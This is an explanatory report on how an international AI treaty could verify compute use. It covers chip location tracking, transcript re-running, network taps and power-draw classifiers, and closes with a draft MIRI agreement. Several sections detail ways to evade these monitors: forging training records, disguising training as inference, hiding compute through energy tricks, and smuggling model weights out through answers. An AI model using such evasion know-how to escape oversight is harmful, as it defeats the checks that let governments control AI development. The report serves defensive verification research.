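Location checking is the furthest along of these mechanisms. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring its data-centre chips, now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install the program, which estimates location partly from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to TechInformed. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the software, but gave no start date. The software then covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Those chips probably account for less than 1% of the world's AI computing power.

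The software can monitor the H100's generation of chips, but it can cryptographically confirm the identity and integrity of only the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Converge Digest. It doesn't control what the chips do. Nvidia says the software contains no kill switch, Wccftech reported.

US congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). The committee version from March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the department a year to do so. That version also accepts periodic on-site audits, so exporters might be able to comply without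 any new chip security. It does not cover chips that stay in the United States or chips that China makes for itself, and a treaty would need to cover both.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them.

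### Attacks by the owner and fears of a backdoor

A state that owns the chips can take them to a laboratory, practise attacks on as many as it likes and keep any success secret. CNAS warns that makers don't typically design commercial security features to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against such attackers among the unsolved problems.

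The designers reply that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. Breaking one chip is of little use to a state that needs thousands, and Petrie and Aarne think tampering with a large share of a data centre's chips without leaving traces would be difficult, even though some Cold War seals could apparently be broken. Ansari also argues for tamper-evident hardware, comparing it to International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards. This is a reasonable answer for declared sites, but it again requires inspectors to examine the enclosures. Scher and Thiergart hope that strong enough FlexHEGs would let a verifier govern chips without knowing where they are, which tamper-evidence alone can't make possible.

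Foreign buyers have the opposite fear, that the country that designed the security hardware will use it against them. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted as a security device although it gave officials a built-in way to read private data. A Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that an American guarantee processor would leak model weights or shut down its data centres in a crisis.

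Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and code, and letting experts from each side cut open randomly chosen chips to check that they match what was published. No single state could change the rules, and the self-destruct mechanism would be separate from the processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting only when two agree, though they concede that this may make it easier for one compromised processor to sabotage the chip.

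These measures would make the guarantee processor easier to trust, but the AI chip beside it would remain a proprietary design with billions of transistors. If the processor relies on the AI chip's own count of its operations, the verifier must also trust the chip's maker. Petrie and Aarne would reduce this dependence by routing the chip's data through the guarantee processor, which could then observe the traffic directly.

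## Recording traffic and re-running declared work

A verifier that doesn't trust the security features inside a chip can ask the owner for records of the chip's work, then repeat some of the work to see whether the records are true. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked this out for large training runs:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy. If the owner could predict these moments, it could load harmless data just in time.
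2. For every training run, the owner keeps a *transcript*. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model processed it, and *checkpoints*, which are full copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each stored hash.
4. Computers that both sides trust re-run a few stretches of the transcript, each from one checkpoint to the next. If the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones, the inspectors accept the transcript and use it to check whether the run followed the rules.

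Inspectors would need to examine few chips to catch a very large run. Suppose each chip stores a hash every ten days on average, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of detecting a violation within 30 days. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 770 for 10^25 and about 24,000 for 3 × 10^23. The calculation applies to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because a hash stored before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove a violation.

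Monitoring the whole world for runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. With today's stock of perhaps 50 million H100-equivalents, the same formula gives about 390 inspectors.

The main weakness of re-running is that the owner could forge the transcript. The owner knows what happened in the run and might spend more computation on a forgery than the run took. Shavit borrowed the re-running test from research on proving who had trained a model, and other researchers have since found ways to fool the original version. One remedy is to make the owner commit to the settings and data before training starts, when the owner can't yet know which weights a chip will record. This is hard to extend to reinforcement learning in which the model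 generates its own data during training. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, but nobody has proved that any set of tests rules out forgery.

Shavit's design also relies on the chip's firmware, which an owner with a good laboratory may be able to alter. Later versions therefore record the work from outside the chip.

### From declaration to leftover chip-hours

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A *network tap* is a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic on a link for later checking. Harack and colleagues combine special-purpose hardware in the monitored data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The hardware forms "digital perimeters" that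 commit the operator to a record of a cluster's traffic. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use some of the chips for secret work, so the verifier must be able to check the record without reading it.

Put together, the proposals give a protocol with five steps:

1. **Declare.** The prover states which code, models and data its clusters are using.
2. **Commit.** Taps compute hashes of the traffic and send them to the verifier with the time. The prover keeps the traffic itself. It can't substitute other data later, because the hashes wouldn't match.
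3. **Sample.** The verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. **Re-run.** The prover loads the data behind those hashes into a trusted cluster, which repeats the work and reports whether the results match.
5. **Account.** The verifier adds up the chip-hours that the confirmed work needed and compares them with the hours the chips were running. If too few are left over for a forbidden training run, the prover passes.

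The trusted cluster has to protect each side from the other. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the chips so that the prover can't rig the test, while the prover controls everything that leaves the building so that the verifier can't steal a model. Such a cluster would be small compared with the data centres it checks, but Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

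Baker and colleagues estimate that storing inference data for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, since some customers pay for services on the understanding that the provider keeps none of their data. The prover could delete records after a few days, or large customers could keep their own. The verifier could also sample the hashes immediately, so that the prover would have to keep only the data corresponding to the sampled hashes.

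Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also expect that the hardware layers could be circumvented until research advances substantially. One part of the tap protocol is to show from the recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code, and they describe this as an unsolved problem.

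### Tapping fibre and copper

The cost of the second step depends on which cables the verifier taps. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives estimates for each part of the network:

| Links | What the taps would record | Share of data-centre cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the outside world | Hashes of all traffic | Under 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | Hashes of all traffic | About 0.3–0.5% |
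| Between groups of servers, over optical fibre | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |
| Within a rack, over copper | Nothing, unless the makers of the network chips cooperate | No estimate |

Links to the outside are cheap to tap because a data centre that serves a language model sends out little data for its size. A unit of 256 Nvidia GPUs might produce 385,000 tokens a second. At 250 bytes per token, including formatting, that is 0.77 Gb/s, which an ordinary network card can handle. A site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 Gb/s. Cankaya estimates that the equipment to tap a hundred times that much traffic would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for Colossus 1, a data centre with roughly 200,000 GPUs.

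Inside the data centre, the same unit of 256 GPUs can exchange about 200 trillion bits a second with other units, far too much to store. Cankaya would put a splitter on every fibre and use an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to the recording equipment. The taps would record about 0.01% of the traffic, but the prover couldn't predict which part. One captured gradient would be enough to identify the computation that produced it. The equipment would cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit's $12 million value. Taps deeper in the network cost more, partly because the operator may have to replace the devices that send and receive the light.

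The prover can't store all this internal traffic either, and if a recomputed gradient differs by even one bit, its hash won't match. The taps might therefore have to keep the sampled data itself, which would make them more sensitive than taps that send only hashes.

Copper is harder to tap than fibre. A fibre splitter diverts 5% or 10% of the light to the verifier and lets the rest continue, without electricity or delay. The newest copper links run close to their limits, and as little as one part in 30,000 of the signal's power may reach the far end. A tap would therefore have to recover every bit electronically before copying it, and Cankaya sees two places to do this. Switch chips already handle the traffic as bits, so a modified switch could copy some of it without delaying the rest. *Retimers*, chips that refresh a signal along the way, could also supply a copy, but they would add a delay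 of about 60 billionths of a second or more at each hop. Both options depend on the manufacturers, and either would need at least a year before production could start.

Manufacturers are also connecting more chips by copper. Nvidia's current racks join 72 chips, and the company plans systems with 576. Google's pods use fibre, but light travels both ways along the same strand, so splitters don't work well. A pod can contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could take place inside a single pod without any data crossing a tap between pods. The verifier would then have to rely on the taps on storage and outside links.

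Encryption could also make the tapped traffic unreadable. Most of the computing power used for frontier AI uses unencrypted internal networks, according to Cankaya, but Nvidia is moving towards encrypting traffic between its chips with keys that the data centre's operator can't read. A prover with such chips couldn't decrypt its own traffic for the verifier. The trusted execution environments that would help two governments test a model in private could therefore make it harder to check how the chips were used.

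### A gateway without a processor both sides trust

A tap processor supplied by the verifier might leak the prover's secrets along with the hashes, and one supplied by the prover might compute false hashes. A processor that both sides trust could solve both problems, but making one would require a chip supply chain that both the United States and China trust.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid this in their design for a Secure Gateway Device, which would sit on the links between a data centre and the outside world. Each side supplies its own processors and watches the other's through optical splitters. For example, the verifier's processor computes the hashes, and a splitter on its output gives the prover a copy of everything it sends. The prover has the original data, so it can compute the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Optical isolators, which let light through in only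 one direction, stop the prover from using the splitter to interfere.

The device also has to stop the prover from hiding messages in the traffic. Network packets have header fields whose values are partly arbitrary, and the timing of packets can carry information as well. The gateway overwrites the arbitrary fields with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule, 10 to 100 milliseconds late. But if one side chose the random values, it could hide messages in those. The two sides therefore generate them together:

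1. Each side picks a number and commits to it, so that it can't change the number later.
2. Both reveal their numbers.
3. The device combines the two. If either number is random, so is the result.

Both sides can prepare these numbers in bulk beforehand, and each can check through its own splitter that the gateway used the right ones.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. So far they have a software simulation that handles about 39 Mb/s, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 Gb/s. Others have built devices that clean packet headers at that speed, so closing the gap is probably an engineering problem. It is harder to ensure that no other route leads out of the building, which means guarding against radio signals, signals over the power lines and people carrying out disks.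 The gateway also doesn't prevent the prover from sending hidden instructions in, because user prompts can contain anything.

### How many records to check

The arithmetic is the same as for missing chips. If a share f of the records is false and the verifier re-runs k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of revealing misreporting in 0.1% of records.

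The share that matters depends on the agreement's ceiling. Take a data centre with 100,000 H100s that each perform 400 trillion FLOP per second all year. If it disguises one forbidden training run as permitted work, the verifier needs this many checks for a 95% chance of picking part of it:

| Size of the forbidden run | Share of the year's work | Records to re-run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.08% | About 3,800 |
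| 10^25 FLOP | 0.8% | About 380 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8% | 37 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79% | 2 |

For a country with 10 million H100-equivalents, the number for a run of 10^25 FLOP rises to about 38,000.

These figures hold only if the verifier samples records in proportion to their computation. If it ignored their size, the prover could pack the forbidden run into a few very large records. The re-running test must also detect every false record. If it detects only half, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

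More checks bring more false alarms. If an honest record failed the test once in 10,000 times, 3,800 checks would have a nearly one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm. A verifier could re-run the suspicious record and the ones around it before accusing anyone, as long as the prover still has the data.

### Why a repeated computation can give a different answer

Language models usually choose each token partly at random. The operator can make those choices repeatable by recording the *seed*, the number from which the computer generates its random values. But even with the same seed, two runs may differ, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order can change the rounding.

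Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. The differences in the results are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then based on different text.

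*Mixture-of-experts* models are also harder to re-run. They send each token through only some of their parts, and if one part is busy with other users' requests, the token may go to another. To check one request, the verifier would therefore have to re-run the whole batch it was processed in.

Training has the same problem, and the weights of two runs from the same starting point gradually diverge. Re-running tests therefore cover short stretches of training and allow some difference in the weights. In some experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, this noise was small compared with the signs of cheating.

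### What current tests catch, and what gets through

A test that allows for honest differences between runs will also miss small dishonest ones. The published tests for language models look for two kinds of cheating: running a model or setting other than the declared one, and hiding information in the answers.

*DiFR* (2025) deals mainly with the first kind. One version compares the tokens and needs 5,000 to 10,000 of them to reliably detect a wrongly configured model. It tests the batch as a whole, so it can't show which answer was wrong. Another version compares the activations inside the model and can detect even a slight reduction in numerical precision using a single token. That sensitivity would be very useful to a verifier, but the prover would have to record activations as well as text.

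Hidden information is harder to exclude. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) studies an attacker who controls a server and smuggles the model's weights out inside ordinary-looking answers. The paper tests its defence on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, the defence cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token, leaving roughly 0.1 bits per token.

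Cankaya and colleagues calculate the effect for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If the prover controlled every answer, 0.1 bits per token would add up to 40 Mb/s, enough to send a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. A prover could then train a forbidden model in secret and remove it through the monitored links while every hash still matched. This is the worst case, because no real cluster runs at full capacity all the time with every answer available for smuggling.

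The same leak would be almost useless for training one model across several sites. Each pod of 128 chips would have about 26 kb/s, so sending a single gradient for Llama 3.1 405B out of the pod would take eight years.

A newer test lets the verifier check for hidden information after every answer while keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a set level, however long the monitoring lasts. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that the test quickly caught every attacker who ignored the seed. Some attackers who accounted for the seed and hid only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection over 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, the cluster above would need about eight days to send out a terabyte. A treaty verifier could check far more than 250 answers in that time, which might be enough to catch an attacker sending out a whole model, but a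 short secret such as a password could still get through.

The better solution is to remove the differences that arise without cheating, so that any mismatch is suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the seeds, repeating whole batches and using whole-number arithmetic, where the order of additions doesn't change the result. Cankaya and colleagues note that inference already repeats exactly in many systems if the hardware, software and batch size are the same. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes its V4 model's outputs repeatable whatever the batch, apparently with little loss of speed. This suggests that exact repetition is practical for large commercial models.

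The verifier would still need the same kind of chip as the prover, perhaps one made in the prover's country. The verifier could imitate that chip on a different one, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead at around 10,000-fold. Cankaya and colleagues propose using the prover's kind of chip without trusting it, and placing taps around it to control what goes in and out.

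### Accounting for the chip-hours

Sampling can only catch false records. A secret training run that never sends data through a tapped link leaves no record to sample, so the verifier also has to show that the chips had no time to run it, which is called *compute accounting*.

The total is easy to measure. Electricity meters can show how long the chips were running, and 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. Estimating how many of those hours the declared work needed is harder, because chips perform anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their theoretical maximum, depending on the task. Baker and colleagues offer three methods:

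- The verifier can assume that the prover ran the declared work efficiently, and calculate chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (the chip's maximum operations per hour × the best achievable utilisation).
- It can estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power use, and limit how many of them the prover may attribute to repeated calculations.
- It can check that the power draw over time fits the declared work.

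In the first method, the verifier has to assume high utilisation, because otherwise a prover with better software could finish its declared work early and secretly use the spare time. But a high assumption makes an honest prover look like it is cheating. If the verifier assumes 44% is achievable and the prover reaches 40%, the declared work accounts for only 91% of the chip-hours. The remaining 80 million chip-hours would be enough for about 10^26 FLOP, or three training runs the size of Llama's.

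Accounting can therefore rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP at this site, which would take 79% of the year's chip-hours. It can't rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take 0.8%, unless the estimates become far more accurate than anyone has shown. Baker and colleagues similarly judge that methods outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly small fraction of undeclared use. For lower ceilings, the verifier would need finer measurements or a physical restriction, such as a traffic limit enforced by counting data without reading its contents.

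A dishonest prover can also exaggerate how much work it did. It might claim to have run the same job several times, or submit code with unnecessary calculations that the chips never performed. The verifier can catch repeated claims by checking for duplicates. To find unnecessary calculations, it would need software or an AI model that inspects the code. Baker and colleagues consider padding code in this way the hardest form of exaggeration to counter.

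## Telling training from inference by power draw and chip activity

Re-running requires the prover to load its code, weights and data into a trusted cluster. A verifier could instead measure the physical effects of the chip's work, which reveal much less. Using such measurements to sort work into types is called *workload classification*. The verifier could take them in three places:

- Counters on the chip report its processor activity, memory use, power draw, temperature and clock speeds. Software that the owner controls normally reads them.
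- A probe clamped around the chip's power cable measures the supply current, and the verifier can own the probe.
- A meter at the building's power input measures the whole site.

The volume of network traffic is a further possibility.

### Why training looks different

In a training step, the *backward pass*, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as much arithmetic as the *forward pass* through the text. Inference needs only the forward pass, so Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, say training uses about three times as much energy per token. The step ends with the *optimiser update*, which changes the weights. During the update the chip mostly moves data to and from memory, so its power draw dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip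 distinguishes training more clearly than any other feature.

In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging gradients. They draw a lot of power while calculating and less during the exchange, a cycle that repeats about once a second in the model used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Inference has no such steady cycle because the mix of users' requests keeps changing. Training also needs memory for the gradients and the optimiser's records.

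Processor activity differs too, but less reliably. Generating tokens is limited by memory speed, which leaves much of the processor unused, but reading a prompt is limited by arithmetic speed, so it looks more like training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training. Classifiers therefore rely heavily on how the readings change over time.

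### The case that disguise is cheap

The prover can run any code it likes, so it can change these patterns. In Scher and Thiergart's illustration, training uses 40% of a chip's maximum arithmetic rate and inference uses 20%. If the prover slows its training to 20% to match inference, the run takes twice as long or needs twice as many chips. The kind of state they have in mind might well accept either. They suggest that for many measurements, a 20% slowdown could be enough to disguise training.

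They were writing in 2024, when researchers had tested such classifiers only on users who weren't hiding anything. Experiments published in 2026 show how much overhead disguising a workload adds and how often the disguise works.

Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They collected 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, that covered training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining and physics simulations. They disguised the training in 421 of the runs. Across all runs, their classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work.

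The disguises worked well against a classifier trained only on ordinary work. It detected 11% of training that was disguised by running at low utilisation, a method close to Scher and Thiergart's trick. The detection rate rose to 59% when the classifier had examples of other disguises but not this one, and to 100% when it had examples of this one.

In the last round, the attackers knew how the previous classifier worked. One of their methods was to run a copy of it and train only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. Their methods hid up to 94% of the training. A classifier retrained on some of these methods detected 43–87% of the training hidden by the others.

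Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were much less effective, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of them even without examples of them to learn from. This is encouraging because a forbidden run would need thousands of chips, but the largest system tested was one server with eight GPUs. The results also hold only if the owner can't falsify the counters, and preventing that would require some of the security hardware described earlier.

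### What a disguise costs

A probe on the power cable avoids the problem of false counters. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one to a single H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, five seconds at a time. They separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that they had left out of the classifier's training data. They then disguised the training in four ways and measured the loss of speed on four of the models:

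| Disguise | Training speed lost | Training detected without examples of this disguise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting the optimiser update into pieces | 28–56% | 100% |
| Throttling the chip | 39–42% | 100% |
| Mixing training steps with inference | 48–56% | 99–100% |
| Mixing inference with LoRA, which trains only a few weights | 34–69% | 48–88%, or 98–100% with an added rule |

The added rule checks for the brief dip in power during the update. LoRA is also a poor substitute for a full training run because it limits what the model can learn.

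At the building's power input, readings are less frequent and many jobs overlap. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre's power draw and used a sonar method for tracking a drifting tone to look for the rhythm of training. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Of the eight disguises, only varying the amount of work sharply from step to step defeated the method, hiding the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the verifier would still catch at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The disguise doesn't slow the chips down, but it makes the model learn less efficiently, and in small-scale tests training needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same result.

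The simulation favours the verifier in two ways. The main training run accounts for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, so a smaller run would be harder to find. The simulated steps are also short, at about 0.7 to 2 seconds. The Llama step in the earlier example takes about six seconds, so the search would have to cover longer steps too.

Scher and Thiergart were roughly right about the overhead of disguising training. The measured disguises make a run take about 1.4 to 3.7 times as long or as much computation, far below the hundredfold slowdown Scher and Thiergart want from a verification mechanism. But accepting this overhead doesn't guarantee concealment. Throttling made training take about 1.7 times as long, and Gargiulo and Kulp still detected all the throttled training once their classifier had examples of other disguises. Throttling lowers average chip activity but doesn't remove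 training's update step or its rhythm.

However, no one has tested these classifiers against a state that has had months to practise evading them. The attackers who knew the previous classifier were the closest to such an adversary, and they were the most successful.

### Recording the signature of approved work

A classifier may also fail because the verifier trained it on the wrong examples. The prover may use different chips, software and models, as well as disguises that the verifier hasn't thought of. Scher and Thiergart propose taking the examples from the prover's own data centre:

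1. The data centre runs approved work, such as inference with its most popular models, while inspectors check the code.
2. The inspectors record the power draw and other measurements, which form the *signature* of that work.
3. The inspectors give up their access to the code, but the sensors stay in place.
4. If later readings depart from the signature, or the operator introduces a new kind of work, the inspectors examine the code again.

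This makes cheating harder, because hidden training has to look like a particular approved job rather than just avoid looking like training. The operator can use harmless prompts during the recording, since a model should draw power in much the same way whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. But the inspectors would still see valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest they might have to live on site with limited contact with home.

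Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea with a current probe on one H200. The 62 runs totalled 23.4 hours, and all the AI work used a model with 168 million parameters. He built the signature only from the approved work, which was reading prompts, generating tokens and idling, so it included no examples of training.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. The disguises included alternating training with inference, running both on the chip at once, and varying the timing of the steps. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in approved inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work.

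These disguises barely reduced detection, but Kimpson didn't adapt them to the detector and didn't include the LoRA method that had worked best against earlier classifiers. His model was also about 2,400 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. One run, in which training and inference shared the chip freely, nearly escaped detection.

The recording is a more serious weakness. Part of it defines what approved work looks like, and the rest sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idling out of both parts, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, so a verifier would notice the mistake at once. When he left it out of only the first part, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

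A prover could deliberately cause the same failure by training during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings hid the run that had nearly escaped detection. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording and later test the monitor with known training. The test should closely resemble disguised training, because the monitor that missed this run still flagged almost all ordinary training.

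The recording should also cover several days, since signatures taken in a single session flagged 29% of ordinary token generation from other days. A real data centre would have many more kinds of approved work to record, and inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code that is running.

### Power as a measure of how much work was done

Power readings are less useful for compute accounting. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia A100 chips and found that it varied 13.5-fold with the number format and nearly twofold with the data. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes less energy than multiplying other numbers. A prover could run its declared work on data that takes less energy to process and use the energy it saved for hidden work.

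In one test, this hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity without raising the total energy above that of an honest run. The theoretical worst case was 116%, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. The figure fell to 5.9% only when the verifier re-ran the declared work, knew the chip's clock speed and assumed that the hidden work resembled one of two tested pieces of a language model. Even 5.9% would be more than enough for the 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example, which took 0.8% of a year's work at a site with 100,000 H100s.

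### False alarms in a large fleet

Because a forbidden run can be such a small share of the work, even an accurate classifier would mostly flag innocent chips. At the same site, a run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 800 chips. If the verifier checked every chip once, Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would give these results:

| Chips | Number | Flagged as training |
| --- | --- | --- |
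| Doing forbidden training | 800 | 791 (98.9%) |
| Doing other work | 99,200 | 3,036 (3.06%) |

Only 21% of the flagged chips would be training. If the verifier repeated the check every 30 seconds, it would get about 8.7 million false alarms a day. It could demand stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but would then miss more training. The classifier would also flag permitted training, because it doesn't measure the size of a run.

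Waiting for repeated flags would also reduce false alarms. Requiring three flags in five windows would cut the false-alarm rate from 3.06% to about 0.03% if errors were independent, but they probably aren't, since a permitted job that looks like training once is likely to do so again.

Kimpson's monitor already used a three-in-five rule, but one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip would still mean about 270,000 a day across 100,000 chips. That figure is very uncertain because the chip was idle for about 95% of the time. There were no false alarms in the half-hour of token generation, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of six an hour.

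The verifier could tell training from inference more reliably by looking at many chips together. A forbidden training run would make hundreds of chips show signs of training at the same time, while random misclassifications would be scattered. This wouldn't help if a single permitted job were misclassified on hundreds of chips at once.

A site-wide meter measures the combined power draw of all the chips. Kimpson and colleagues calculated a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for a day's observation. At that rate, the world's roughly 500 data centres above 10 MW would together produce one false alarm every two days. The real number would be higher, because other work with a regular rhythm can also set off the detector. Inspectors could plausibly follow up a few hundred alarms a year by reviewing code or re-running recorded work. However, the meter would probably miss a run that used only 800 of a site's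 100,000 chips.

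## A draft agreement, its inspectors and whistleblowers

A treaty has to give inspectors the right to enter a building before they can fit a power meter or a network tap, and it has to specify who decides what a suspicious reading means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a treaty in 15 articles, with commentary.

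They work at MIRI and think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction if developers build it before they know how to control it. Their treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades, while people keep using existing models. They acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for it didn't exist. Even a much milder limit on training would need inspectors and a procedure for disputes, so the draft is a useful test case for readers who reject its premise.

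### How low to set the ceiling

The draft has four main limits:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for *post-training*, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a declared, monitored site.

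Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as the ceiling for a training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so nobody can withdraw them. The post-training limit would still rule out large modifications to them.

The authors would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They set the ceiling on computation low because nobody knows how much makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms keep getting more capability from the same amount. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that current models are already very capable.

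The cluster limit follows from the ceiling, since 16 H100s would need around two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 Gb/s, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gb/s because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. This threshold only helps to define a cluster, and is 25,000 times the 1 Mb/s that Scher and Thiergart propose for an interconnect limit.

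Koopmanschap and Barten compare these thresholds with those in three other proposals: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025). The H100 figures in the table assume the chip's rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
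| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The first two proposals would ban Llama's training run, and the other two would require a licence for it. Aguirre's cap on speed applies to running a model, but Scher and colleagues would let monitored chips run existing models at any scale.

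A high ceiling is easier to verify, because a site that could exceed it alone in a reasonable time is probably large enough for satellites to find. But it would also let developers legally train models with a thousand times as much computation.

The numbers are based more on judgement than on measurement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists further proposals from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The lowest, from Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is a millionth of the ceiling that Miotti and other colleagues proposed two years later.

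### The council and the off switch

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would run the chip register, coordinate inspections and choose the verification methods. In an emergency its director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Either council member could veto any decision by the technical body.

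Each state would have 120 days to bring its clusters into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. The register would record how the chips in each cluster are connected, because inspectors would need this information to enforce an interconnect limit. The deadline looks optimistic, since the authors expect that some states would first have to build more data-centre space.

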